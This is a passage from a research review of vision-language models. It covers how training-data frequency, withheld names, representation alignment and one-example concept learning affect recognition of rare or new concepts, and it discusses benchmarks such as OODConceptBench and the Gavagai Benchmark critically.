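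Capping the number of image-text pairs per search query, as CLIP's developers did, does not remove the imbalance. Parashar and colleagues looked at the published query statistics of MetaCLIP, which has the same cap of 20,000 pairs. The average query had about 1,200 pairs, and more than half had fewer than 50, including "tailed frog" and "poke bonnet", a kind of hat.

### Rare names for common things

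A low count for a name doesn't always mean the category is rare. LAION has ten times as many captions with "ATM" as with "cash machine", the name ImageNet uses. Parashar and colleagues replaced each category name with its most frequent synonym, without changing the model or the pictures. Average accuracy over eight test sets rose from 62.6% to 66.0%. Accuracy rose from 68.0% to 76.6% on a set of flower species, but only from 62.9% to 63.6% on ImageNet.

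ChatGPT had suggested "big cat" as a synonym for "tiger", but a model could confuse "big cat" with the ImageNet category "tabby cat". Parashar and colleagues therefore kept a synonym only if its text vector was closer to that of the original name than to that of any other name on the list.

Since only the words changed, the model must already have been able to recognise the extra pictures it now classified correctly. It lacked a strong link between the less common name and what the thing looks like. Image generators made the same mistake. When asked for a "thorn apple", which is a flower, one generator drew an apple covered in thorns, but it drew the flower correctly when asked for a "datura".

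However, giving each category its best-known name closed only a small part of the gap between the rarest categories and the rest. Across nine test sets, the least frequent fifth of the categories improved from 52.5% to 56.9% and the others from 65.7% to 67.8%, so the gap shrank from about 13 points to 11.

Parashar and colleagues then retrieved up to 500 LAION pictures per category, trained a simple classifier on the unchanged CLIP model's vectors for them, and combined it with the classifier made from the synonyms. Accuracy rose from 18.0% to 29.6% on aircraft models and from 64.0% to 74.0% on bird species. CLIP had already trained on these pictures, so its image vectors evidently contained distinctions that classifying with its text vectors had missed. But the gain was limited to the more frequent categories, where accuracy rose to 72.5%. On the least frequent fifth it fell slightly, to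 56.0%, probably because LAION had few good pictures of those categories to retrieve.

### Known things in new combinations

If models can recombine what they have learned, as the reduction view requires, the frequency of the parts should predict success on new combinations. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, using two sets of captioned photographs in which a model has to match captions to pictures or pictures to captions. They kept the test items whose objects had all appeared in training, but never all together in one image-caption pair. The CLIP models found the right picture for a caption about as often with these items as with familiar combinations, and were only slightly worse at finding the right caption for a picture.

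The frequencies of the individual objects also predicted success. Wiedemer and colleagues averaged them with the geometric mean, which for two objects is the square root of the product. If one object appears in 100 pairs and the other in a million, the geometric mean is 10,000, while the ordinary average is about 500,000. A rare object therefore lowers the predicted success of any combination that includes it.

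This is good evidence that CLIP models combine what they know, but the test for newness was lenient. A photograph with five objects counts as new if no training pair contains all five, even if any two of them often appear together. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge this. They also rely on the same kind of zero counts that are doubtful for single concepts.

*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) comes to a less favourable conclusion. It measures how much more often two concepts occur together in the training data than they would by chance, given how common each one is:

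$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

CLIP then had to classify generated pictures that each paired an ImageNet category with an accessory. Accuracy correlated very strongly with PMI (0.97) and was 14 points higher for common pairings than for uncommon ones. The two studies used different tasks. A model may be able to find the right photograph among others from one or two distinctive objects, but this is less likely to work when it has to classify an object next to an unexpected accessory. So a model can often recognise familiar things in a new combination, but less reliably when the things rarely go together.

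### A benchmark of difficult concepts

All of these counts require public training data. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, instead chose concepts they expected to be difficult and tested 37 contrastive models on them. Their benchmark, OODConceptBench, has 560 short phrases in seven groups of 80. They collected pictures for the phrases by web search and image generation, then removed those that closely resembled common ImageNet categories or a set of rarer categories. The full set contains the remaining 30,752 pictures. The hard set contains the 14,285 of these that had low similarity to the phrase they were collected for.

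A model gets credit for recognising a concept if the similarity between the picture and the concept's phrase is above a threshold set separately for each model. To set it, Luo and colleagues took 2,000 ordinary pictures, of things such as handwritten digits and pets, and recorded each picture's highest similarity to any of the phrases. The threshold is the 1,901st of these values in ascending order, so about 5% of the ordinary pictures exceed it.

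The best model, a version of EVA-CLIP from 2023, recognised 79.8% of the full set and 59.6% of the hard set. Newer models were not always better. The table compares the averages of the models from 2021 and 2025.

| Group | Full set, 2021 | Full set, 2025 | Hard set, 2021 | Hard set, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected by change over time | 30.4% | 54.2% | 12.7% | 43.8% |
| Synthetic or fictional | 74.3% | 94.1% | 37.4% | 86.0% |
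| Cultural blind spots | 77.8% | 66.2% | 30.4% | 38.5% |
| Fine detail and texture | 56.4% | 59.5% | 16.0% | 28.2% |
| Unusual surroundings | 58.7% | 72.9% | 21.1% | 50.8% |
| Unusual viewpoint or scale | 60.3% | 69.8% | 24.2% | 57.2% |
| Misleading text in the picture | 74.8% | 84.2% | 32.5% | 62.8% |

The large gains on the hard set are mostly uninformative because its pictures were filtered using only OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32. The set contains only pictures with a similarity below 0.3031 under that model, whose recognition threshold is 0.2949. The model could therefore succeed only on pictures in the narrow range between the two values, and it scored 15.0%. All five models from 2021 are OpenAI CLIP models, and three are the same size as the one used for filtering, so the selection put that group at a disadvantage.

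The decline on cultural concepts is also misleading, because the 2025 group consists of four versions of SigLIP 2, a different family of models. The earlier SigLIP models averaged about 55% on cultural concepts in the full set, and SigLIP 2 reached 66%. The family improved, but it started well behind OpenAI's CLIP. Luo and colleagues say that the comparisons by year are only descriptive.

A high similarity may also not amount to recognition. Zero-shot classification compares how well different names fit a picture, whereas this test scores one phrase at a time. For the CLIP model above, a picture with a similarity of 0.28 to its own phrase fails even if every other phrase fits it worse, and a picture that scores 0.31 passes even if a wrong phrase scores 0.35.

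The labels may be a bigger problem. Luo and colleagues removed unusable files by hand but left in pictures that a web search had returned by mistake, expecting the filters to deal with them. The filter for the hard set keeps pictures that fit their phrases badly, so it probably selects for these mistakes. Some of the models' failures may therefore be correct judgments that the picture does not show what the phrase describes. There is no human score, which would have helped show how many.

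### Where frequency stops explaining errors

Night snakes are rare in captions, and CLIP recognises them less than 10% of the time. A herpetologist can identify one, and so could a model trained on enough labelled pictures. The same goes for most of the 290 concepts in "Let It Wag!". In these cases the correct answer is settled and the model has not learned it, so they are not examples of Waismann's open texture. On both the reduction view and the relocation view, such failures should become rarer as the training data grows. The log-linear trend shows only that this takes a great deal of data.

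The trend is less reliable when the correct label is less clear. Parashar and colleagues found a strong link between frequency and accuracy on most of their test sets, but not on one of textures. Its categories include "dotted" and "polka dotted", although everything polka dotted is also dotted, and "smeared" and "stained", which people use interchangeably. More training pictures of stained cloth wouldn't help a model predict which of the two words an annotator had picked.

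Udandarao and colleagues saw something similar among the most frequent concepts, where accuracy sometimes dipped. They suspect this is because some very common words have several meanings, such as "watch", "fly" and "bar", and others are so broad that they overlap with narrower categories, as "dog" does with the breeds in ImageNet. "Cup" and "bowl" are also common words, and counting captions that contain them cannot establish the boundary between the two categories.

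People probably also disagree about some of the rare categories. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that generative models do worse on emotions with rarer names, such as "contempt" and "helplessness". It estimates rarity from how often the words appear in general writing, because the models' training data is not public. But people may disagree more about which faces show contempt than about which show happiness. If so, even a model trained on plenty of examples would score badly against a single correct label. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need several people's judgments of the same faces.

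## Categories whose names were withheld from the images

Because a search of the training data can miss pairs of images and names, some researchers control the pairs themselves. They take an image encoder trained on pictures and a language model trained on text, and train only the layer that connects them, called the projector, on pictures with text. They leave certain names out of that text. The image encoder can still tell the things with those names apart, and the language model can still describe them, but no training example has paired their pictures with their names.

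Such a model should often find the right name anyway if the reduction view is correct, but should fail until it is given the pairs if the relocation view is correct. Two studies from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions.

### General words

*Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues, 2026) used 17,336 photographs of 1,216 specific kinds of thing, which fall under 53 general categories such as "bird", "vegetable" and "kitchen tool". The image encoder was DINOv2, which was trained only on images, and the language models were mostly versions of Qwen3. Xu and colleagues trained the projector on yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a parrot in this image?", and for the "no" questions they picked a wrong category at random. In the strictest version, none of the training questions contained any of the 53 general words. The projector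 learned to connect pictures of crows with "crow" and pictures of parrots with "parrot". They then showed the model new photographs of crows and parrots and asked whether there was a bird in them.

They scored the answers by macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". Each F1 score combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with how often it gives that answer when it should. Always giving the more common answer would score 39.2 on this test, and answering at random would score about 50. With the largest language model (8 billion parameters), the score was 78.4. The smaller models, down to 0.6 billion parameters, also did better than chance.

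The model must have learned from text that crows are birds. When Xu and colleagues replaced the trained language model with an untrained copy of the same network, the system still learned the specific names but was close to chance on the general words. Using an image encoder trained on captions (SigLIP) made no significant difference.

The language model might only be applying a rule, "if it is a crow, it is a bird", to whatever the projector has learned to call a crow. To test this, Xu and colleagues trained new projectors on false names. In one version they shuffled the names within each general category, so pictures of penguins might be labeled "crow" and pictures of eagles "cardinal". In the other they shuffled the names across all categories, so pictures of kayaks might be labeled "crow" and pictures of hummus "cardinal". If the model were only applying the rule, it should call the kayaks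 birds.

| Names in training | Score on withheld general words |
|---|---|
| Correct | 78.4 |
| Shuffled within each general category | 79.8 |
| Shuffled across categories | 50.0 |

When names were shuffled across categories, the model did no better than random answers, but shuffling them within a category did no harm. Xu and colleagues explain this by visual coherence, the average cosine similarity between the DINOv2 vectors of the pictures in a category. Average coherence was 0.27 for the real categories and 0.12 after the shuffle across categories. The shuffle within categories left it unchanged because each category kept the same pictures. Among the real categories, the model also scored higher on the more coherent ones. How well the language model knew a category from text alone made no detectable difference.

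DINOv2 supplied both the pictures' vectors and the measure of coherence, so "coherent" here means similar according to DINOv2, which may not match what people find similar. People also group things by use, so the pictures under "school supply" may not look alike, and a model that extends words by appearance will be less reliable for such categories.

In a smaller experiment, Xu and colleagues tried to separate coherence from correctness by swapping names between whole categories, so that all the vegetables were given the names of vehicles and vice versa. This left the categories equally coherent. The model scored 51.5 on the general words, against 57.5 with correct names, a difference that was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues count both scores as above chance because always giving the more common answer would score 34.7. But random answers would again score about 50, so the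 experiment provides little evidence about whether a model would learn to call a coherent set of vegetables "vehicles".

### Specific names

In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) withheld specific names instead. Their main example is the zebra, as in the reduction argument. An image classifier easily separates zebras from other animals, and a language model can say that a zebra is a horse-like animal with black and white stripes. They ask whether a model built from the two will name a zebra if its projector was never trained on pictures of zebras paired with the word.

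The researchers built two small models from a frozen ImageNet classifier and a frozen GPT-2, an early language model. One wrote captions, and the other matched pictures to texts. They trained the connecting layers on captioned photographs, after removing any whose text named a zebra, banana, pizza, umbrella or toothbrush, or whose picture probably showed one, as judged by a CLIP model. For a larger test, they trained LLaVA-1.5, a generative model with 7 billion parameters, on an image encoder that had learned only to classify ImageNet pictures. They withheld 15 things in all, five from each of three models, and then showed each model about 100 pictures of each withheld thing.

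| Model | Names withheld | Full training data |
|---|---|---|
| Small, choosing among 1,000 names | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Small, writing captions | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| Large, describing the picture | 21.5% | 87.3% |

The small tests cover only five things, so the estimates are rough, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. More elaborate connecting layers did not help, as the captioning model recognised between 1.2% and 2.2% of the withheld things with three different types. After training, the large model's language component still retained the names and could answer written questions about them.

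In its wrong answers, the large model described one pizza as a large round pie with a crust, one umbrella as a kite, and one zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe". With the zebra, it picked up the stripes and something of the animal's shape, which is much of what the reduction argument requires, but it did not get from those features to the word "zebra".

The large model's 21.5% could mean that larger models fail less often at this. Gideoni and colleagues looked for other explanations. A model might mention a toothbrush only because the picture shows a bathroom, so they asked it to name just the main object, in at most eight tokens (words or parts of words). It still recognised 19.6%, so lucky guesses in long descriptions weren't the reason. Leaks in the training data are more likely to matter. In an early run, their filter removed "toothbrush" but not "tooth brush", and the roughly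 20 pairs that slipped through made the model recognise toothbrushes much more often. A stricter picture filter roughly halved the large model's score, which also suggests leaks. But a stricter filter also removes more pictures that merely resemble the withheld thing, and a model may need those too.

The 20 stray pairs also show that the model could learn most of the missing link between picture and name from a few examples. This agrees with the relocation view, but if 20 pairs are enough, the errors need not last long for anything that people photograph and name.

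### Why the two results differ

The natural way to reconcile the studies is to suppose that a language model can extend a general word to things that look alike and that the whole system can already name, but can't by itself attach a new specific name to a picture. In the first study, the projector had learned to connect crows with "crow", and only the word "bird" was missing. In the second, no part of the system had learned to connect zebras with any word.

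This also suggests a mechanism, though neither study tests it. The projector maps a picture of an unfamiliar thing near familiar things that look similar, so a zebra ends up near giraffes and horses. Its exact position doesn't matter for the word "animal", which covers that whole area, but it does for "zebra", which covers only one spot that the projector was never trained to locate. Shuffling names across categories would break up these areas, so no single region would correspond to birds.

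Other differences between the studies could explain the results instead. Model size can't account for much of the difference, because the largest model in the first study has 8 billion parameters and the large model in the second has 7 billion. The first study's smallest model, with 0.6 billion, still did better than chance. The second study's small models are even smaller and use a much older language model, which may partly explain their especially low scores.

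Training differs more. Xu and colleagues trained the projector on 1,216 categories, with a question about each picture, while the small models in the zebra study were trained on ordinary captions, which cover fewer kinds of things and cover them unevenly. A projector trained on more categories may be better at placing new ones. The large model's language component was also adjusted during training, which might have made it less likely to produce words that no longer appeared in the training data, but the small models did even worse with theirs frozen.

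The most serious difference between the studies is how they scored answers. The first study put the general word in a yes-or-no question and picked the wrong category at random, so a model could do well just by telling a bird from a kayak. In the second study, the two models that wrote descriptions had to produce the exact word, so "pie with a crust" counted as a failure. The matching model chose from 1,000 names that included the correct one, and its 3.8% is about 38 times chance. The same model might score well on a yes-or-no question about zebras.

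How well a map from images to words appears to work can depend heavily on the score. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023), Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues averaged an image encoder's vectors for the pictures of each of several thousand concepts, and a language model's vectors for each word across Wikipedia sentences. They fitted a linear map from the picture vectors to the word vectors on 70% of the concepts and tested it on the rest, with 79,059 words to choose from. With the best pair of models, the right word ranked first about 5% of the time and was among the 100 nearest words 64.1% of the time. A control that used only word length and frequency put the right word among the nearest 100 less than 1% of the time.

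Li and colleagues found that a word's 100 nearest neighbours correspond roughly to a broad class of meaning, while the nearest ten are mostly synonyms and other forms of the word. Within this one study, a single map usually placed unseen pictures in the right broad class but seldom at the right word. This comparison supports the proposed interpretation and does not involve differences in size and training. In most cases, concepts whose pictures varied less also mapped better, as expected if visual coherence helps.

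A direct test would withhold both "bird" and "crow" from one model and ask about each in the same way. Neither study did this. Another useful test would ask the model that called a zebra a giraffe whether the picture showed an animal. On this reading, it should answer correctly.

### When a linear map exists

Gideoni and colleagues blame the failure on a mismatch between the two sets of vectors, and give a condition for when a simple projector can bridge them. Let $v_i$ be the image encoder's vector for concept $i$ and $w_i$ the language model's vector for the same concept. A linear map $T$ with $T(v_i) = w_i$ for every concept exists if and only if, for all numbers $a_i$,

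$$\sum_i a_i v_i = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_i a_i w_i = 0$$

A linear map can send every image vector to its word vector only if every linear relation among the image vectors also holds among the word vectors. For example, if the image encoder's vector for zebra is exactly the sum of its vectors for horse and stripes, a linear map that sends horse and stripes to their word vectors must send zebra to $w_{horse} + w_{stripes}$, because linear maps preserve sums. If the language model's zebra vector is different, no linear map can send all three image vectors to their word vectors. The condition is also sufficient. One can choose as many linearly independent image vectors as possible and send each to its word vector. This determines where the map sends the remaining image vectors, and the condition guarantees that they go to their own word vectors.

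Suppose a projector is trained on images of horses and stripes, with the name "zebra" withheld. The image vectors are (2, 0) for horse and (0, 1) for stripes, so a zebra is (2, 1). The language model's vectors are (1, 0) for "horse" and (0, 3) for "stripes". The projector must therefore halve the first number and triple the second, which sends the zebra image to (1, 3). If the language model's vector for "zebra" is (4, 1), the image is projected to the wrong place, and the nearest word there could be anything.

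A stronger condition is that every pair of concepts has the same dot product in both models. A linear map then exists that preserves all distances. The squared length of $\sum_i a_i w_i$ depends only on the dot products, so it equals the squared length of $\sum_i a_i v_i$. If one sum is zero, so is the other, and therefore the first condition holds.

To see whether real models meet these conditions, Gideoni and colleagues compared similarities between pictures with similarities between their captions. These typically differed by 3.3 times as much as the similarities from two text models did. In one example, an image encoder gave two city scenes a similarity of 0.96, while their captions, about red buses and a spire at night, had a similarity of 0.44. They also collected pictures for 746 concepts used in word analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". The text models had the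 right answer among their top ten more than 75% of the time, and the image models less than 45% of the time. They conclude that no linear map between image and text representations can preserve the concepts, and that larger models won't fix this because it comes from the data.

The measurements are convincing, but they don't support so strong a conclusion, because the condition depends on the direction of the map. An analogy that holds among words but not among pictures rules out an exact map from words to pictures. A projector maps pictures to words, and it can map pictures that don't form an analogy to words that do. Similarly, the argument that a caption like "green" loses the exact shade counts against recovering the picture from the caption, but a projector only has to discard that information.

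The condition also usually holds when there are fewer concepts than entries in each image vector, because the vectors are then usually independent. A common size of image encoder has vectors of 768 entries, more than the 746 concepts, so an exact map would almost certainly exist. But it would only match up the concepts used to build it, like a dictionary, and would give no information about any other concept. Many of the analogy concepts, such as "unreasonable" and "smartest", are also hard to photograph, so the test is a poor guide to concepts such as zebras.

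A model can name things correctly even when its image and text encoders represent similarities differently. CLIP's image and text encoders differed from each other 2.9 times as much as two text models did, nearly as much as encoders trained separately. Yet a CLIP model that had ordinary training pairs for the five withheld things chose the right name for 79.2% of their pictures. The mismatch therefore seems to matter mainly when a model has to get from names it was trained on to one it wasn't.

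### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The zebra result bears on the proposal in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a single statistical model of the world. If the hypothesis is right, a large enough image model and a large enough language model will arrange concepts in the same way, and a few image-text pairs will be enough to line them up. This would be a strong reason to expect fewer unforeseen cases.

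As evidence, Huh and colleagues measured how often an image model and a language model agreed on which items were similar. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, they found the ten most similar pictures according to the image model and the ten most similar captions according to the language model, then counted the items that appeared in both lists. Three shared items would give a score of 0.3. Better language models had higher scores. The researchers acknowledged from the start that different senses may carry different information, as touch conveys shape but not colour, and that this may limit convergence.

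Image and language models agree mostly at a coarse level. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), their agreement score was 0.135 with 1,024 items but fell to 0.008 when the models could choose neighbours from 15 million. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. With few items, an image model and a language model may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. With millions, the image model may pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. The score stayed stable when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, always containing 1% of the items. Longer captions narrowed the gap only up to a point.

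Other work has found similar limits. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects the measures for the effects of chance and network size. After this correction, shared neighbours remain, but most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement disappears. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the hypothesis is about full agreement, while the evidence for it, shared neighbours, meets one of the weakest criteria for agreement. Gideoni's team say they have ruled out only a strong version of the hypothesis, and that partial alignment probably exists.

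The two withheld-name studies suggest that representations of words and images agree coarsely but not finely. Coarse agreement is enough to identify a bird, while identifying a zebra requires fine agreement. But there is some evidence that specific names can also transfer. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) worked with ImageNet classifiers that had never seen text. For each word, they computed the direction in a language model's internal vectors that most increases the chance of producing that word, and they did the same for each class in the classifier. They fitted a rotation between the two sets of directions on about 585 class names. Then they rotated the language model's directions for 120 other names into the classifier and added them to its internal vectors, which raised the score of the matching class.

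Transferring a direction from the language model to the classifier had an effect 23% as strong as that of the classifier's own direction for the class. For transfer from the classifier to the language model, the figure was 20%. About two thirds of the effect was shared with related classes, so the direction for one kind of dog would mostly raise the scores of dogs in general. The intended class still rose more than all its relatives in 47% of tests, against 29% by chance, so some specific information transfers, but too little to name a thing reliably. These classifiers had also learned from human labels, which already divide pictures into the categories that words name. The method found no such match between the language model and the DINOv2 and DINOv3 encoders, which learned without labels.

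### Alignment and other failures

Gideoni's team suspect that the same mismatch lies behind other well-known failures, such as miscounting the legs of altered animals. They trained 37 LLaVA models that differed only in their image encoder and measured how well each encoder's neighbours agreed with the language model's. Models with closer agreement did better on four tests of common failures, including matching captions that differ only in word order and judging simple geometry. The correlation was close to zero on two tests of visual and spatial reasoning, which the team take as a sign that the encoders that agreed more closely weren't just better in general.

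The correlation doesn't show that alignment prevents failures, as Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge. They changed the encoder, and with it everything it had learned. Of the 37 encoders, 26 were versions of standard ones with further training on narrow tasks such as detecting watermarks or reading chest X-rays. Such training can make an encoder worse at everyday pictures, which would lower both its agreement with a language model and its test scores. These 26 also derive from a few common encoders, so the 37 aren't independent cases. If the reasoning tests were too hard for all the models, they are a weak control, because no property of the encoder could have changed the scores much.

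The measure of agreement was also the count of shared neighbours that Koepke and colleagues found to be coarse. The correlation may therefore reflect how well an encoder separates broad categories, which would help on many tests for reasons unrelated to language. Showing that alignment is the cause would require improving it in one encoder without improving its vision, and checking whether the failures become rarer.

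## New categories taught with one example

The withheld-name experiments suggest that a few captioned pictures can teach a model a missing name. People can also supply a name while using a model, by putting a picture of the new thing in the prompt, naming it, and asking about other pictures. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's parameters don't change, so it has to infer what the name covers from the prompt alone. The hardest version gives it only one example.

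### Gavagai

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine described the difficulty in 1960, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* retells his story. A linguist meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit", and checks by asking "Gavagai?" when another rabbit appears and again when an owl does. The speaker says yes to the rabbit and no to the owl, so the guess looks right. But a second linguist who had guessed "Lo, an undetached rabbit part" would have got the same answers, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it.

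Quine held that no amount of evidence about what speakers say and do could settle whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to rabbit parts, and that there is no fact about it to discover. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, mentions counterexamples proposed by Evans and Fodor. Research on models takes from Quine only a milder problem, in which one picture fits many meanings but further evidence can rule some of them out.

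This problem also differs from open texture. Quine's speaker uses a word with an established use that the linguist doesn't know. Everyone knows how people use "cat", but that use doesn't settle whether the giant cat is one. A word that someone has just made up and applied once has both problems, because the listener doesn't know what the speaker meant by it and the speaker may not have decided.

### How children narrow the possibilities

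Children learn words quickly despite all this, apparently because they treat some possible meanings as more likely than others. The best-known example is the shape bias, the tendency to extend a new name to things of the same shape. *Investigating the shape bias in typically developing children and children with autism* describes a child who learns "ball" from a round blue ball and then uses the word for other round things but not for other blue ones. Typically developing children do this reliably from about 18 months.

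In the standard test, an experimenter names a made-up object and shows the child several others, one of which has exactly the same shape. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* points out that the child hardly has to analyse such simple shapes. The test mainly measures whether the child knows that shape matters more than colour, size or texture.

Children seem to get this knowledge from language. According to *Coordination of Caregiver Naming and Children's Exploration of Solid Objects*, most of children's first nouns, such as "ball" and "spoon," name solid things that are similar in shape, and children with a different mix of early words don't show the shape bias. *Beyond modeling abstractions* describes an experiment that gave 17-month-olds intensive training on names for made-up categories, each with its own shape. These children developed the shape bias earlier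 than usual, and their vocabularies grew faster than those of a control group.

Another tendency is mutual exclusivity, the assumption that a thing has only one name. A child who knows the word "cup" and hears "dax" while looking at a cup and a strange gadget will tend to take "dax" as the name of the gadget. Both tendencies narrow down the many features of an object that a new word might refer to, and *How children generalize novel nouns* suggests that this is why they help. More examples help too. *Relation between dimensional distinctiveness and comparison format* reports that children who compare two or more examples are more likely than children who see only one to extend a new word to things of the same kind, rather than to things that look similar.

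### Ruling out meanings with counterexamples

*What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) presents the Gavagai Benchmark, which tests how well models narrow down the concepts a picture could be showing. A model sees one picture that shows an unnamed concept (the positive example) and a few that don't (the negative examples), then decides whether a new picture shows the concept.

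They treat each picture $I$ as a set of visual attributes $V(I)$, and a concept as a set of attributes that a picture must have in full. At first, every non-empty set of the positive example's attributes is a candidate for the concept. A negative example rules out any candidate whose attributes it has in full. With a positive example $I^+$ and negative examples $I^-_1, \dots, I^-_J$, the remaining candidates are

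$$\mathcal{H} = \left\{h \subseteq V(I^+) : h \neq \emptyset \text{ and } h \nsubseteq V(I^-_j) \text{ for every } j\right\}$$

Suppose the positive example of a new category is a camel with snake scales and tiger stripes. The category could be defined by any one of these three attributes, any pair of them, or all three, which gives seven possible definitions. A negative example of a pig with the same scales and stripes rules out "scales", "stripes" and "scales with stripes", leaving "camel", "camel with scales", "camel with stripes" and "camel with both".

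If the one example of a new category is a camel with scales and stripes, the category could be "camel", "camel with scales", "camel with stripes" or "camel with scales and stripes". The model may be able to classify a new picture without knowing which of the four is right. A plain woolly horse fits none of them, so the answer is no. A plain woolly camel fits only "camel", so the answer depends on which candidate is right. A second positive example, such as a camel with scales but no stripes, would rule out the two candidates that include stripes, but "camel" and "camel with scales" would still give different answers for the woolly camel.

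Ogata and colleagues avoided this by always making the concept a single attribute in their artificial pictures. With the pig as the negative example, the concept can only be "camel", so the woolly camel counts as a positive case. If the negative example is instead a woolly camel with tiger stripes, the concept becomes "scales". The benchmark reuses the same positive example and test pictures with different negative examples, so a model can't succeed by noticing what stands out in the positive example.

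An image generator made 1,600 pictures by combining eight animal shapes with five textures and five patterns. Four people checked them, and 1,103 passed. Each of the 1,809 test items has two pictures that show the concept and six that don't. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on pictures that show the concept and its accuracy on those that don't, so a model that always answers no gets 0.5.

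Visual similarity is not enough to do well. A rule that accepts a picture if its CLIP similarity to the positive example is higher than its average similarity to the negative ones scored 0.608. The leading models scored much higher, but they did best when they also received a hint that the concept depended on exactly one of shape, texture and pattern.

| Model | Examples only | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
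| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.714 | 0.886 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.748 | 0.904 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.551 | 0.659 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.605 | 0.671 |

A couple of sentences therefore improved the models' answers without any new pictures. They cut down the features that a new word might refer to, roughly as early vocabulary seems to do for a child. Adding a full list of the possible shapes, textures and patterns made almost no further difference for Qwen3-VL 32B and Gemma 4 31B, so the improvement came from telling the models which kinds of feature to consider.

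Ogata and colleagues conclude that even the strongest models have trouble working out for themselves which meanings to consider. That may be partly unfair to the models, because without the hint the examples don't settle every answer. A model that allows for combinations of attributes can't tell whether the woolly camel shows the concept, and the same is true of every test picture that the benchmark counts as showing it, which is a quarter of all the test pictures. Some of the errors without the hint may therefore be reasonable answers to an unclear question, marked wrong because the benchmark's makers had a single attribute in mind.

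The researchers noticed this and tested the two parts of the hint separately on six models with publicly available weights. All six had already been told that one hidden rule explained the labels. With only that information, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.631. It scored 0.656 when also told the three kinds of attribute, with combinations still allowed, and 0.593 when told instead that only one property mattered. Qwen3-VL 32B gained from either part and most from both. These two models' difficulty was therefore at least partly in finding the relevant features. Because of the cost, Ogata and colleagues did not repeat this with GPT-6.1 Terra or Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unclear how much of the gain of about 0.16 to 0.17 came from each part.

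### Errors of seeing and errors of reasoning

Even with the hint, the two leading models did worse when the concept was a pattern (0.81 and 0.82) than when it was a shape (0.94 and 0.96). This looks like the shape bias, but stripes and spots may just be harder to see. A model can fail on this benchmark by misreading the pictures or by reading them correctly and drawing the wrong conclusion.

To separate errors in seeing from errors in reasoning, Ogata and colleagues tested 16 models with public weights, replacing the pictures with written descriptions such as "shape: horse, texture: sheep wool, pattern: plain". They first gave each model its own descriptions of the pictures, mistakes included. They then corrected the seeing by giving the model accurate descriptions, and separately corrected the reasoning by passing the model's own descriptions to a program that eliminates candidates without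 error.

| Model | Own readings, own reasoning | Accurate descriptions, own reasoning | Own readings, perfect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.714 | 0.777 | 0.828 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.719 | 0.849 | 0.793 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 0.681 | 0.959 | 0.718 |

InternVL3.5 38B reasons almost perfectly from accurate descriptions but often misreads the pictures. Qwen3-VL 32B gains more from perfect reasoning than from perfect seeing. Of the 16 models, nine gained more from better reasoning and seven from better seeing. Fifteen scored at least 0.97 when given the rule and accurate descriptions, so they could apply a concept once they had it, and their difficulty was in working it out from examples.

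Many of the models were bad at combining evidence from several negative examples. The pig with scales and stripes rules out both wrong attributes at once. A pig with scales and spots and a horse with wool and stripes rule out the same two, but only if the model uses both pictures. Given accurate descriptions, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.954 when one negative example was enough and 0.717 when it had to combine several. The leading models hardly have this problem. Using the pictures themselves, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.896 when one example was enough and 0.874 when it had to combine several, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.906 and 0.902. The reduction view predicts this kind of improvement, although the concepts here consist of features the models already knew.

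### Species described since 2025

The benchmark's other half uses species that are probably new to the models. Ogata and colleagues collected photographs of 297 species (285 animals and 12 fungi) that biologists have formally described since 2025. The model sees one picture of a new species and three pictures of other species. It then has to say which further pictures show the new species, without having to name anything. Half of the test pictures show it, so guessing scores 0.5.

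The difficulty depends on how closely the other species are related to the new one. Biologists divide each phylum into classes, then orders, families and genera. When the other species come from the same phylum but a different class, a new frog may appear next to a loach, a turtle and an anglerfish. When they share a genus, a new jumping spider appears next to other jumping spiders with much the same shape and colours. BioCLIP 2, in the last column, is a contrastive model trained on pictures of living things.

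| Other species share its | GPT-6.1 Terra | Gemini 4 Argon | BioCLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phylum | 0.975 | 0.926 | 0.826 |
| Class | 0.955 | 0.944 | 0.920 |
| Order | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.763 |
| Family | 0.791 | 0.804 | 0.730 |
| Genus | 0.757 | 0.762 | 0.682 |

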